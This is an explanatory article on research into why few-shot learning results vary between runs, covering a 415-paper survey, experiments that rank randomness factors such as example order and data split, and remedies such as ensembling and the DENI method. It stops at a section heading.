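# Kempelen Institute research on the stability of learning with limited labelled data

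## Why results from few labelled examples vary, and what the survey of 415 papers found

Learning with limited labelled data covers machine learning tasks where only a few examples come with the right answer, or label. For example, a developer building a program to sort film reviews into positive and negative might have a handful of sorted reviews instead of many thousands. Methods for these tasks often work well, but their results depend considerably on chance. The same model, run twice on the same dataset with the same settings, can get noticeably different scores because the software makes many small random choices, such as which examples to use and in what order, and these differ between runs. The random seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, determines these choices, so runs with the same seed make the same ones.

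Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, measured the effect on the small "base" version of Flan-T5, a language model that Google released in 2022. They gave the model two labelled examples per class and asked it whether sentences were positive or negative. Over 200 runs that differed only in their random choices, the model's F1 macro scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, had a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 2.24 points. For each class, F1 macro combines the share of the model's guesses that were right with the share of the true cases that the model found, then averages the classes with equal weight.

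A spread of 2.24 points can make a worse method look better. If the scores follow a bell curve, two runs of this model differ by about 2.5 points on average. If a rival method is truly one point worse and varies just as much, it will come out ahead about 38 times in 100 when each method is run once. A one-point margin is realistic. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared the chance variation on standard tasks with the improvements that successive papers had reported, and found the two to be of similar size.

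Chance enters at different points in the three approaches that matter most here.

- In-context learning leaves the model unchanged. The user writes a prompt containing an instruction, a few labelled examples and the new item, and the model continues the text with a word that stands for a label, such as "good" for a positive review. Someone, or some program, has to pick the examples and put them in order.
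- Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on the labelled examples. The usual recipe for BERT, a Google text model from 2018, puts a new final layer on the model and trains for a few rounds in small steps. The new layer starts from random values, and the examples arrive in random order.
- Meta-learning trains a model over many small tasks so that it can adapt to a new one from a handful of examples. In the best-known method, MAML, each round adapts a copy of the model to a task and then adjusts the original according to how well the adapted copy did. Here the random choices include the training tasks and the examples used for adaptation.

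### Where the research came from

Branislav Pecher began studying the problem as a doctoral student in Brno and at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies (KInIT) in Bratislava, where Mária Bieliková and Ivan Srba supervised him. He started with misinformation. CEDMO, the Central European Digital Media Observatory, describes his job as automating parts of fact-checking, a field where the few labels are spread across languages and tasks.

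In his 2022 research plan, *Transferability and Stability of Learning With Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher treated stability as a step towards finding out what allows a model to carry knowledge from one dataset to another. He had tried transfer learning and the meta-learning method Reptile on stance detection (working out what position a text takes towards a claim) in false-information data. Both improved performance, but the results were visibly unstable. He therefore put stability first, because randomness could otherwise invalidate any finding about transfer. The plan already included interactions, where the effect of one random choice depends on the outcome of another.

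Branislav Pecher's dissertation, *Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data to the Effects of Randomness*, won an award for excellence, according to his KInIT profile. He now studies what happens inside large language models and works on audits of social media platforms for harmful behaviour.

### What the survey covers

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova wrote two versions of the survey. *On the Effects of Randomness on Stability of Learning* (2023) covered 134 papers. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024), the final version, covers 415, and *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted it in September 2024.

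The survey defines learning with limited labelled data as any approach designed to cope with a lack of labels, typically with between 0 and 50 labelled examples per class. Stability is how much small, random changes in data and parameters affect the outputs of a model or learning algorithm. Robustness, which the survey does not cover, concerns larger or systematic changes, such as test data from a different source or inputs that an attacker has altered. Reproducibility is broader than stability because it also depends on selective reporting and on whether researchers share their data and code.

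A randomness factor is a chance decision in training or prompting, such as the order of the examples. Each state the factor can take, such as one particular order, is a configuration. The survey sorts the factors into groups.

- Data: which examples from a larger pool count as labelled (label selection), how the data divide into training, validation and test sets (data split), which examples go into the prompt or serve for adaptation (sample choice), and their order (data order). Task choice, added noise and small changes in prompt wording also belong here.
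- Parameters and training: the random starting values of the model, random operations inside it, and the random seed.
- Implementation and hardware: differences between software versions, the scheduling of parallel processes, and floating-point rounding.

A further group holds borderline cases such as the number of examples, which a researcher normally sets on purpose. Prompt format is a randomness factor in the survey, but in their 2024 experiments the same team treats it as a systematic choice, meaning a deliberate decision about the setup. The random seed is also awkward to treat as a single factor, because it usually controls both starting values and data order. Varying only the seed can show that results change, but not whether starting values or data order caused the change.

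The team searched for papers using an adapted version of PRISMA, a standard procedure for systematic reviews. They searched computer science libraries and the proceedings of leading conferences for work from 2017 to July 2024 that combined "few shot" or "meta learning" with words such as "stability", "variance" or "randomness". They checked how each paper used those words and kept about 5% of the results. They then followed citations in both directions and repeated the filtering until they found nothing new. They had dropped "robustness" and "reproducibility" from the query because these returned too many irrelevant results, so a paper that used only those terms could enter the survey only through a citation.

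Of the 415 papers, 254 only recognise the problem, for example by averaging several runs. Of the 161 that study it, 56 investigate the effects of randomness, 27 look for the origin of these effects, 112 propose or test ways to reduce them, and 33 deal with comparisons and benchmarks. These counts add up to 228 rather than 161 because many papers do more than one of these things. About four times as many papers work on remedies as look for causes, even though the causes are still in dispute.

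### What the literature shows

Research attention has gathered around a few factors. Pecher and colleagues counted how many of the 161 papers address each factor within each approach:

| Randomness factor | In-context learning (96 papers) | Fine-tuning (35) | Meta-learning (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample choice | 51 | 6 | 9 |
| Prompt format | 46 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Data order | 37 | 11 | 2 |
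| Random seed | 7 | 20 | 3 |
| Starting values | not applicable | 13 | 1 |
| Label selection | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Data split | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Much of this pattern arises because language models attract the most researchers and prompts are easy to reshuffle. Of the 56 papers that investigate the effects of randomness, 46 work with text. Very few test models across several languages or on data unlike their training data, although the effects were larger where researchers did use unfamiliar data.

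Reported effects vary widely in size. Some experiments found a spread of only 1 to 5%, which is enough to reorder a ranking of similar models. In studies of in-context learning that varied the prompt format, the examples or the order of answer choices, differences averaged about 30% and reached 70%. Fine-tuning BERT repeatedly and keeping the best run could produce a model that outperformed BERT's more recent successors.

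The number of runs behind such figures is mostly arbitrary. The survey found 3, 5, 40, 41, 86, 100 and 1,000, usually with no reason given. In the Flan-T5 illustration above, averaging three runs of each method still leaves the worse one ahead about 29% of the time, and it would take 28 runs of each to bring that below 5%. The number of runs grows quickly when several factors are varied together, and three factors with five configurations each already require 125.

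On many questions the papers contradict one another. Some authors found that larger models vary less; others found no effect, or the reverse. Some saw the same factor dominate on every dataset, while others saw the dominant factor change from one dataset to the next. The nearest thing to an agreed result is that more labelled examples reduce the variation, with diminishing returns. Even that has exceptions, since several studies found no significant gain from extra examples and one found harm. The quality of the examples may be part of the reason: in some work one well-chosen example steadied the results as much as 16 random ones. (In one passage Pecher and colleagues write that more samples reduce "stability", but their summary makes clear that they mean variance.)

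### The gap of 90 points in meta-learning

The largest difference in the survey is up to 90%, between results from the best and worst adaptation data in meta-learning. It comes from *On sensitivity of meta-learning to support data* (Agarwal, Yurochkin and Sun, 2021), which tested six meta-learning algorithms on three image benchmarks. In each task, the model adapted to one, five or ten labelled images from each of five classes that were not in its training data, then classified new images. Random guessing would score 20%.

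Agarwal and colleagues searched for the labelled images that give the lowest and highest accuracy. To find the worst images, their search starts with a random image for each class, tries all 400 candidates for the first class, keeps the one that gives the lowest accuracy, and moves on to the next class. In one task with a single image per class, accuracy was 73.5% with the first snail picture they tried. It fell to 53.8% with the worst snail picture, to 37% once the worst red pepper was added, and to 2.9% after the search had also covered beds, plains and telephones. The same procedure finds the best images if it keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy at each step.

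For MetaOptNet-SVM, one of the stronger algorithms, average accuracy over tasks on the benchmark CIFAR-FS was 5.3% with the worst images, 70.8% with random ones and 87.7% with the best. Ten images per class raised the worst case only to 22.2%. The 90-point gap is therefore between two deliberately selected extremes, out of some ten trillion possible sets of five images per task. Agarwal and colleagues write that the harmful examples "are not prevalent". Their existence is still a serious finding for anyone who plans to use such a system where failures are dangerous, especially as the harmful images mostly looked ordinary and carried correct labels. But the gap is little guide to what a change of seed typically does, and the survey cites it alongside spreads from repeated random runs without distinguishing the two.

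They also tried to remove the weakness by training the algorithms on the worst images. This worked on the training tasks, where MetaOptNet-SVM's worst-case accuracy rose from 9.7% to 93.5%, but on new tasks the worst case stayed at about 5%.

Their explanation is geometric. The algorithm turns each image into a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions and draws a boundary between classes. The classes in the snail task were easy enough to tell apart, since a classifier trained on all 400 candidates per class reached 94.3%. But a boundary based on one point per class can tilt badly if the points are unrepresentative. Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for two bell-shaped clusters in *d* dimensions, each with spread σ, whose centres lie on opposite sides of the origin. If each centre is (*d* + √(2*dt*) + 2*t*)σ from the origin, a boundary drawn from one random point per cluster makes almost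 no errors, with probability at least (1 − e^(−*t*))². For *t* = 3 that is about 90%. The required separation grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, though the theorem does not establish whether a smaller separation would be enough. Pecher and colleagues list the cause of this sensitivity as unknown and do not discuss the geometric explanation, so their summary of the paper seems too pessimistic to me.

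### Seven open problems

From these findings the survey derives seven problems for the field.

1. Studies look at a small fragment of the randomness, mostly in language models and with one to three factors at a time.
2. Few of them work out how important each factor is, although a standard deviation of 1% means one thing for a model scoring above 90 and another for a model scoring 20.
3. Most experiments ignore interactions, and so may blame one factor for variation that another causes.
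4. Researchers tend to boil their runs down to a single mean or standard deviation, which may not represent the real distribution of results.
5. Papers on the same setting reach contradictory findings.
6. Effective remedies are missing for many factors, and the general one, which repeats the training and combines the predictions, is expensive.
7. Comparisons and benchmarks seldom take randomness into account.

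### How far the survey's claims hold

The survey tripled in size between its two versions, which left some inconsistencies. One passage states that no paper investigated parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of parameters, but the summary a few pages later cites larger effects in the few works that studied it. These inconsistencies are minor, but two of the survey's larger claims need more care.

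Pecher and colleagues call the data split the most important factor when summarising the investigations, but when discussing open problems they report no consensus on neglected factors such as this one. Some papers find it insignificant, and others find it to be the largest source of variation. The first claim rests mainly on work by Bouthillier and colleagues, who varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks in image analysis, language and biology. Resampling the data produced the most variance, and the model's random starting values generally produced less than half as much.

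But those tasks used ordinary benchmark datasets, not a few labels per class. Bouthillier and colleagues also trace the variance from resampling largely to the limited size of the test sets. If a model gets 90% of all possible items right, the binomial formula gives its measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 0.95 points on 1,000 test items and 3 points on 100. This measurement error would occur even if the model never changed. The survey, by contrast, describes the data split as affecting results mainly by changing which examples the model is trained on.

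The team's own experiments give the claim some independent support, but only for part of the field. Pecher and colleagues found that data split and label selection mattered most in fine-tuning, while sample choice mattered most in in-context learning. They used 1,000 labelled examples per dataset, and their test items also changed between runs. The data split is clearly worth controlling when fine-tuning, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the most important factor in learning from a few labels generally.

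The other claim is that neglected interactions are a main reason why papers disagree. Other groups have also found evidence that interactions exist. They produced five of the six works the authors cite for strong effects of interactions and experimental setup, and they first noticed that sensitivity to data order can disappear when the examples are well chosen. The argument that these interactions help explain contradictions across the whole literature is the authors' own, and its most direct test is their 2024 study. Pecher had also planned to study interactions before the survey appeared, so the idea did not come only from the 415 papers.

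Some of the disagreement could simply come from using too few runs. With five runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Two careful teams with five runs each could therefore disagree about whether larger models vary less, even without any interaction. Deciding between the explanations requires experiments that control the other factors and use many more runs.

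## Experiments that isolate one source of randomness at a time

The best-known disagreement between papers about randomness concerns the order of the examples in a prompt. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, four labelled examples from SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences marked positive or negative. Reordering the four could move accuracy from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found similar swings in GPT-2 and GPT-3. How well an order worked for one model barely predicted how well it worked for another. Across the 24 possible orders of four examples, the scores of a small and a large GPT-3 had a rank correlation of 0.05.

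Zhao and colleagues traced much of the effect to a bias towards recent answers. When a prompt ended with two negative examples, GPT-3 strongly favoured "negative" regardless of the new sentence's content.

Later papers found much less sensitivity to order when the examples were carefully chosen. Li and Qiu (2023), in *Finding Support Examples for In-Context Learning*, reported that performance depended less on order with their selected examples than with random ones. Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, tried all 24 orders of four well-chosen SST2 examples on three models. Average accuracy was between 87% and 90%, with standard deviations of 3.0 to 5.2 points.

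Pecher and colleagues say the sensitivity disappears in this later work. That is too strong, since a deviation of 3 to 5 points is still substantial, but the drop does need explaining. They hypothesised that an interaction was responsible, and that earlier studies had attributed variation to data order when it came from the choice of examples. They designed their 2024 experiments to test this.

### How the method works

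The procedure amounts to filling in a table of F1 scores and then summarising it. Each column is one configuration of the factor under study, such as one ordering of the examples. Each row is one fixed setting of the other factors, such as the data split and the choice of examples.

1. Fix all the other factors at random and run the model N times, changing only the factor under study. Calculate the standard deviation of that row.
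2. Repeat this for M different settings of the other factors, which gives M rows.
3. Average the M standard deviations. The result, c_std, is the variation that the factor contributes.
4. Calculate the mean of each row, then the standard deviation of those M means. The result, m_std, is the variation that comes from the other factors.
5. Run the model N × M more times with every factor random. The standard deviation of these runs, gm_std, is the overall variation.

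The importance score is then

importance = (c_std − m_std) / gm_std.

Pecher and colleagues call a factor important if its score is above zero, which means that it contributes more variation than all the other factors together.

They compared this with two simpler strategies. The "random" strategy varies everything at once, so it measures roughly the overall variation, whichever factor the researcher is studying. The "fixed" strategy holds the other factors at one setting, which fills in a single row of the table. This isolates the factor, but the result depends on which row the researcher happened to get.

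### A worked example

For Flan-T5 on SST2, the overall deviation is 2.244 F1 points. The random strategy gives 2.131 for data order, and the fixed strategy gives 3.014, which is more than the overall deviation. The fixed strategy's figure is so high because it happened to use a set of examples that is unusually sensitive to order.

Averaged over many rows, the contribution of data order falls to 0.869. The row means have a standard deviation of 1.928, so the importance score is (0.869 − 1.928) / 2.244 = −0.47. For sample choice, the same calculation gives (2.123 − 0.844) / 2.244 = 0.57. In this case the new method clearly corrects a misleading result. (Pecher and colleagues describe 200 runs per factor for language models, but identical figures appear in their appendix for a version with 1,000 runs and the full test set, so the example probably comes from that larger experiment.)

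### Which factors mattered

The experiments covered five factors: label selection, data split, data order, sample choice and the model's random starting values. They used seven text datasets. SST2, CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) have two classes each. AG News has 4 news topics, TREC has 6 question types, SNIPS has 7 kinds of user request, and DB-Pedia has 14 encyclopedia topics.

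For in-context learning, the team used Flan-T5, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a further-trained version of Mistral. They gave the models two examples per class and did 200 runs per factor (N = 10, M = 20). They fine-tuned BERT and its successor RoBERTa with 1,000 runs per factor. They also used 1,000 runs for three meta-learning methods, but only on the two-class datasets. The methods were MAML, its simpler relative Reptile, and Prototypical Networks, which assign a new item to the class whose average example is nearest. The whole study took about 5,400 GPU hours.

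Averaging the scores that Pecher and colleagues list for each model and dataset gives this picture:

| Factor | In-context, 2 classes | In-context, 4–14 classes | Fine-tuning, 2 classes | Fine-tuning, 4–14 classes | Meta-learning, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data split | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Label selection | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Sample choice | 0.24 | 0.12 | not applicable | not applicable | −0.18 |
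| Data order | −0.28 | 0.07 | 0.25 | −0.14 | 0.55 |
| Starting values | not applicable | not applicable | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.12 |

The fine-tuning results are the most consistent. Across all seven datasets, the average score is 0.52 for data split and 0.34 for label selection, and both score above zero for both models on every dataset. Data order and starting values matter on the two-class datasets, but their effects mostly disappear on the others. However, the 1,000 labelled examples amount to an average of 500 per class on a two-class dataset, ten times the survey's usual upper limit, and part of the data-split score reflects measurement error because the test items change.

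The random seed can also affect the explanations for a model's predictions. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 models per dataset with different seeds. Even equally accurate models could differ in which words appeared to drive a prediction, and the size of the difference depended on the class and the task.

For in-context learning, Pecher and colleagues name sample choice as the most important factor, with an average score of 0.25, which matches the average without Flan-T5. With all four models included, sample choice averages 0.17 and data split 0.23, so the ranking depends on whether Flan-T5, a small model, is included. Their average of 0.16 for data order on the multi-class datasets also seems to leave out Zephyr, which they mention as an exception. Including Zephyr lowers that average to 0.07.

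The meta-learning scores need more caution. Pecher and colleagues conclude that data order matters most, and its score for Reptile on MRPC is 1.31. A score above 1 should not occur if all the runs draw their configurations in the same way. For Reptile, the average F1 was 61 in the fully random runs but only 40 in the data-order runs, although random shuffling should give about the same average in both. Prototypical Networks on SST2 show a smaller drop, from 80 to 76. The two sets of runs probably sampled different orders, so the scores are based on runs that aren't comparable. Pecher and colleagues take the drop as further evidence that order matters. They may be right, but the scores still don't reliably measure its relative importance.

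Sample choice, by contrast, had little effect in meta-learning. Agarwal and colleagues found a 90-point gap between the best and worst adaptation images, but here the models adapted to 15 random examples per class, from the same two classes they had trained on. Pecher and colleagues say the result could differ for unfamiliar classes.

### Classes, shots and prompt wording

Data order scored below zero for all four language models on SST2, from −0.16 for Mistral to −0.53 for LLaMA-2. It tended to score higher on datasets with more classes, reaching 0.41 for LLaMA-2 on DB-Pedia. A prompt for 14 classes also contains 28 examples, compared with 4 for two classes. To test whether prompt length was the cause, the team changed the number of shots while keeping the classes the same, and the score for data order stayed level or fell.

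The number of classes is therefore a plausible explanation, but it is not established, because the datasets also differ in subject and difficulty and no experiment varied the number of classes within a single dataset. Zephyr also does not fit the pattern well, with scores of −0.42 for 6 classes, 0.29 for 7 and 0.01 for 14.

More shots did make sample choice less important. On SST2, its importance score for Zephyr fell from 0.39 with two shots to 0.02 with ten. This drop is consistent with a single odd example having less effect in a longer prompt.

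Prompt wording complicated the main conclusion most. The standard prompt described the task and listed the possible answers. The team also tried three minimal formats, such as the input followed by "Sentiment?" or "It was", without any other explanation of the task. With these formats, data order often became important again, even with the new method. Flan-T5's results varied most across formats, while those of Mistral and Zephyr were more stable.

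### What a negative score means

A score below zero does not mean that a factor has no effect. The clearest example is Mistral on SST2. Data order scores −0.16, so it counts as unimportant, yet reordering the examples produced an average standard deviation of 8.6 F1 points. The score is negative only because the other factors contributed even more. On DB-Pedia, LLaMA-2 has the highest data-order score of any language model in the study, and there the deviation was 3.7 points. Someone who wants reliable results from Mistral should still worry about order. (Some of Mistral's variation may come from the form of its answers, since it often replied "neutral" or added an explanation, and the team counted answers like "neutral" as wrong.)

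The score is also not a share of the total, because standard deviations do not add up. If all the runs sample the same configurations, the variances roughly do, and c_std² plus m_std² is close to gm_std². A factor then scores zero when it accounts for about half of the variance, which sets a high bar for "important". The data-order average of −0.28 on two-class datasets corresponds to roughly 31% of the variance.

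Even these variances overlap. For Flan-T5 on SST2, the squared contributions of label selection, data split, sample choice and data order add up to 14.5, while the overall variance is 5.0. One reason is that an interaction counts towards every factor involved in it. Another is that changing the data split or the pool of labelled examples also changes which examples appear in the prompt. The contributions of label selection, data split and sample choice therefore partly measure the same effect, which helps explain why they are almost identical here, at 2.1 to 2.2 points.

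The scores are fairly imprecise too. With 20 rows and normally distributed means, the 95% confidence interval for m_std runs from about 0.76 to 1.46 times the measured value. A score within about 0.2 of zero could easily have the opposite sign, and many of the in-context scores are that close. The scores also depend on the size of the test set. When the team cut it to 1,000 items for Flan-T5 on SST2, the score for sample choice fell from 0.57 to 0.36, and the score for label selection fell from 0.56 to 0.37. The team tested the larger language models only with 1,000 items.

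### Did the early studies blame the wrong factor?

Pecher and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not consistently sensitive to data order, even with randomly chosen examples. Their data support this conclusion but would not support a claim that order has no effect, since data order scored above zero in 15 of the 27 combinations of language model and dataset.

Their explanation for the earlier findings, that researchers had overlooked interactions, is less convincing. Zhao and colleagues drew ten different sets of four examples and measured accuracy for every possible order of each set. Lu and colleagues used 24 orders for each of five sets in most of their experiments. Both designs vary the order of a fixed set of examples and repeat this over several sets, much as the 2024 method does, so the choice of examples cannot have caused the swings in accuracy within a set.

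The models and prompts are a more likely source of the disagreement. GPT-2 and the original GPT-3 were not trained to follow instructions, whereas the four language models in the 2024 study were. The early studies also used minimal prompts, with a review followed by "Sentiment:" and a label. Pecher and colleagues saw data order become important again under those conditions. A follow-up, *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026), attributes a significant part of prompt sensitivity in general to such minimal prompts.

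The two groups can both be right because they also asked different questions. Zhao and colleagues measured how far reordering can move a score and found a difference of nearly 40 points, while Pecher and colleagues tested whether reordering moves the score more than other sources of randomness do. Even in 2021, the effect varied by task. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points on SST2, but 7.3 on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences.

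### Newer evidence on order

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication. They tested 15 models, including the small commercial model GPT-5 nano, with ten sets of examples in ten orders each. They also averaged standard deviations over rows, but compared order directly with the choice of examples instead of with all other factors combined. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.25 percentage points from changing the examples and 1.97 from reordering them. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

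The underlying figures agree well with those of the 2024 study, although the findings appear to contradict it. All five classification datasets that Li and colleagues used have at least four classes, and on these, changing the examples had a 9% larger effect than reordering them. On the multi-class datasets of Pecher and colleagues, sample choice contributes 2.92 F1 points on average and data order contributes 2.76, a difference of 6%. The gap is wide only on their two-class datasets, at 4.67 against 2.99. Within classification, the popular view that the choice of examples matters much more than their order therefore seems to hold mainly for two-class tasks. The view also has some support outside classification. On tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as mathematics problems, Li and colleagues found that changing the examples had a 46% larger effect than reordering them.

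Other recent results suggest that the task makes a large difference.

- *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports a small effect in its own setting of text classification and linear regression, where the standard deviation across orders was about 11% of the average loss, a measure of the model's error.
- *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) describes drastic differences for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on a task that combines two simpler ones, depending on whether the combined examples came first, in the middle or last.
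- Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, compared classification with reasoning problems whose examples include worked solutions. In classification the variation across orders stayed low with many examples. In reasoning it grew as they added examples, both for an ordinary model and for one trained to reason at length. They used only five orders per setting, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but the same trends appeared with a second sample of examples.

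The last of these results limits how widely one can apply the 2024 finding that extra shots do not make order more important. Pecher and colleagues tested only English classification, using models that were small or compressed to 4-bit precision. They suspect that some models' training data included SNIPS and DB-Pedia. They also expect larger models to be more sensitive, which would mean that their results understate the problem, but Li and colleagues found larger models slightly more stable.

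Average scores can hide another kind of instability, because accuracy stays the same if a new order corrects as many answers as it makes wrong. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that a large proportion of individual answers from Llama-3.2-3B were sensitive to order across eight random orders. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) treats the same problem as a wider reliability issue for models that handle images as well as text. The 2024 study measured only F1 macro, so it cannot show how often a user would get a different answer to the same question.

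## Methods for reducing the variation and how well they work

Most of the papers that study randomness in detail propose or test ways to reduce the variation. Nearly all of these methods target one suspected cause, so they may do little if the real cause is different. Researchers still disagree about what causes the variation in fine-tuning.

### Competing explanations of unstable fine-tuning

In their survey, Pecher and colleagues describe how explanations for the variation changed over time. Early papers attributed the variation to forgetting. With few labels, a model overfits, loses some of what it learned in pretraining and relies on shallow cues such as individual words. Some remedies for this constrain its training, for example by updating only part of the network or adding noise. Others first train the model on a related task with plenty of labels.

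Later papers argued that forgetting was only a symptom. In runs that did worse than guessing, they found vanishing gradients, meaning that the corrections training sends back through the network had shrunk to almost nothing. They attributed this to poor settings, such as too few training steps, and to top layers that pretraining had made too specialised. If they are right, training for longer in smaller steps and restarting the top layers from random values is an easy fix.

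A third group of papers attributed the variation to under-specification. Several solutions can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data, and which one the model reaches depends on chance. Researchers combine several models, or look for training data that rules out more of the bad solutions, because better settings would not solve this problem.

The last two explanations are compatible, because vanishing gradients can explain why some runs fail completely, while under-specification can explain why successful runs still differ.

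Bui and Wang (2026) offer a newer explanation of the failures in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*. They compared a failed and a successful run of RoBERTa-large. In 90% of the failed run's training steps, the corrections from examples the model already got right opposed those from examples it got wrong, so the two tended to cancel out. The conflicts were milder in the successful run. Comparing two runs can't establish whether the conflict causes the failure or only accompanies it, but a remedy based on this idea worked well, as described below.

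*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) compared language models fine-tuned from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. Longer pretraining could make the models less stable, possibly because they had overfitted to the pretraining data.

### Letting many models vote

Ensembling can reduce variation from any source, so the user doesn't need to identify the source first. The user trains several models with different random choices and takes a majority vote on each prediction. If one model makes a mistake by chance, the others can outvote it. The survey therefore treats ensembling as the only general remedy, and for some factors, such as nondeterministic hardware, it is the only remedy available. But ten models take ten times as much training, and normally ten times as much computing for every prediction.

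Voting also removes only the variation caused by factors that differ between the models. If all ten models learn from the same 1,000 labels, voting does not remove the effect of any peculiarities in those labels.

Bui and Wang tested ensembles on six language tasks with ten seeds each. RoBERTa-large on its own had an average accuracy of 78.7% and an average standard deviation of 11.1 points, because some runs failed completely. Ensembles of three models reduced the deviation to 4.4 points, and ensembles of nine reduced it to 0.6 and raised accuracy to 85.3%. Small ensembles were risky because most of their members could fail at the same time. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, ensembles of five still had a deviation of 12.1 points, while ensembles of seven had 0.8.

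Methods that needed less computation did much worse. Stochastic weight averaging, which averages the parameters of one model at several points in training, left a deviation of 7.8 points. NoisyTune, which adds noise before fine-tuning, lowered average accuracy to 71.3%. On COPA, a task about cause and effect, all ten NoisyTune runs gave the same answer every time. They all scored 55%, so their deviation was zero. A low deviation is therefore a sign of success only if the average is also good.

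### How DENI works

In *Fighting Randomness with Randomness*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2024) tried to get the benefit of an ensemble without training ten models from the start. Their method, Delayed Ensemble with Noisy Interpolation (DENI), trains one model and splits it into several versions for short periods. In their main experiments, ordinary fine-tuning took 1,250 steps, and DENI divided these as follows.

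1. Train one model for 375 steps.
2. Add random noise to make ten slightly different versions, and train each for 125 steps.
3. Average the parameters of the ten versions into a single model, and train it for 125 steps.
4. Make ten noisy versions again, train each for 125 steps and average them.
5. Train the averaged model alone for 375 steps.
6. Make ten final versions, train each for the last 125 steps, and let them vote on every prediction.

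The single model trains for 875 steps in total, and the three phases with ten versions add 3,750. That makes 4,625 steps, which is 3.7 times as many as ordinary training, compared with 10 times for a full ensemble.

DENI adds noise only to newly initialised parameters, which are the final classification layer and, in parameter-efficient tuning, the small set of parameters that the method adds. When the team added noise to every layer, slightly too much made the model worse than guessing and slightly too little had almost no effect. DENI also scales the noise to the spread of the parameters it changes, so the exact amount matters less.

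Pecher and colleagues suggest that the final versions can share their other layers, so that ten predictions take little more computation than one. This would work only if those layers stayed identical during the last 125 steps, which full fine-tuning does not normally ensure.

### What the DENI experiments found

The team compared DENI with nine other strategies on the seven text datasets from their study of individual factors. They used the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a smaller variant of BERT), with 1,000 labelled examples and 20 seeds. They tested full fine-tuning and three parameter-efficient methods: LoRA (which trains about 2% of the parameters), IA3 (about 0.5%) and UniPELT (about 10%).

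These are the results for fully fine-tuned BERT, including each half of DENI on its own. The averages come from the scores that Pecher and colleagues list for each dataset.

| Method | AG News: F1 (deviation) | Seven datasets: average F1 (average deviation) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 84.95 (0.482) | 85.40 (0.53) | 1 |
| Ten-model ensemble | 85.56 (0.304) | 86.36 (0.27) | 10 |
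| Delayed ensemble only (step 6) | 85.17 (0.291) | 85.68 (0.24) | 1.9 |
| Noisy interpolation only (steps 2–4) | 86.81 (0.760) | 86.89 (0.61) | 2.8 |
| DENI | 87.67 (0.261) | 87.52 (0.25) | 3.7 |

On AG News, DENI raised the score by 2.72 points and cut the deviation by 46%. The ensemble raised it by 0.61 points and cut the deviation by 37%. (The paper's text once gives 87.67 as the score for noisy interpolation alone, but its table has 86.81.)

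Across the seven datasets, DENI is more accurate than the ensemble and needs less computation. The two are about equally stable, and DENI has the lower deviation on only four datasets. Noisy interpolation accounts for most of DENI's gain in accuracy but slightly increases the variation. The delayed ensemble cuts the variation by more than half and barely changes the accuracy, so someone who only wants steadier results could use it alone, with about a fifth of the computation of a full ensemble.

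This works surprisingly well. The ten final versions share one starting point and 90% of their training, so a vote between them should not remove variation that arose earlier. Perhaps much of the variation comes from small fluctuations late in training. The survey does describe work in which models' predictions for individual examples kept changing from one step to the next.

The gain in accuracy is also large for a method that adds no new data. BERT scored 88.65 on AG News when trained on up to 55,000 labels, and DENI closed about three quarters of the gap to that score with 1,000 labels. Bui and Wang did not include DENI in their comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable.

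A thousand labels is a lot for this field, and the methods helped more when there were fewer. On the question dataset TREC, with 30 examples per class, BERT scored about 60 without the methods and 80 with them, and the deviation fell from 4.34 to 0.45. With five examples per class, DENI's deviation was 2.1 points and the ensemble's was 3.4.

The team also tried adding paraphrases written by GPT-3.5. For fully fine-tuned BERT, this doubled the computation DENI required and improved most scores by 0.2 to 0.6 points, but the improvements were not statistically significant. Using more than two paraphrases per example made ordinary fine-tuning worse.

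Pecher and colleagues suggest that training fewer parameters can itself reduce instability, but their figures offer little support for this. Without a remedy, the average deviation over the seven datasets was 0.53 for full fine-tuning, 0.54 for UniPELT, 0.65 for IA3 and 1.30 for LoRA. Bui and Wang found that parameter-efficient methods varied less than full fine-tuning but still produced failed runs.

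DENI's main limitation is that it targets only the randomness from the starting values, the order of the examples and random operations inside the model. All 20 runs used the same training and test data, so the experiments don't show whether DENI helps with label selection or data split, the two factors that mattered most for fine-tuning in the team's other study.

### A cheaper way to prevent failed runs

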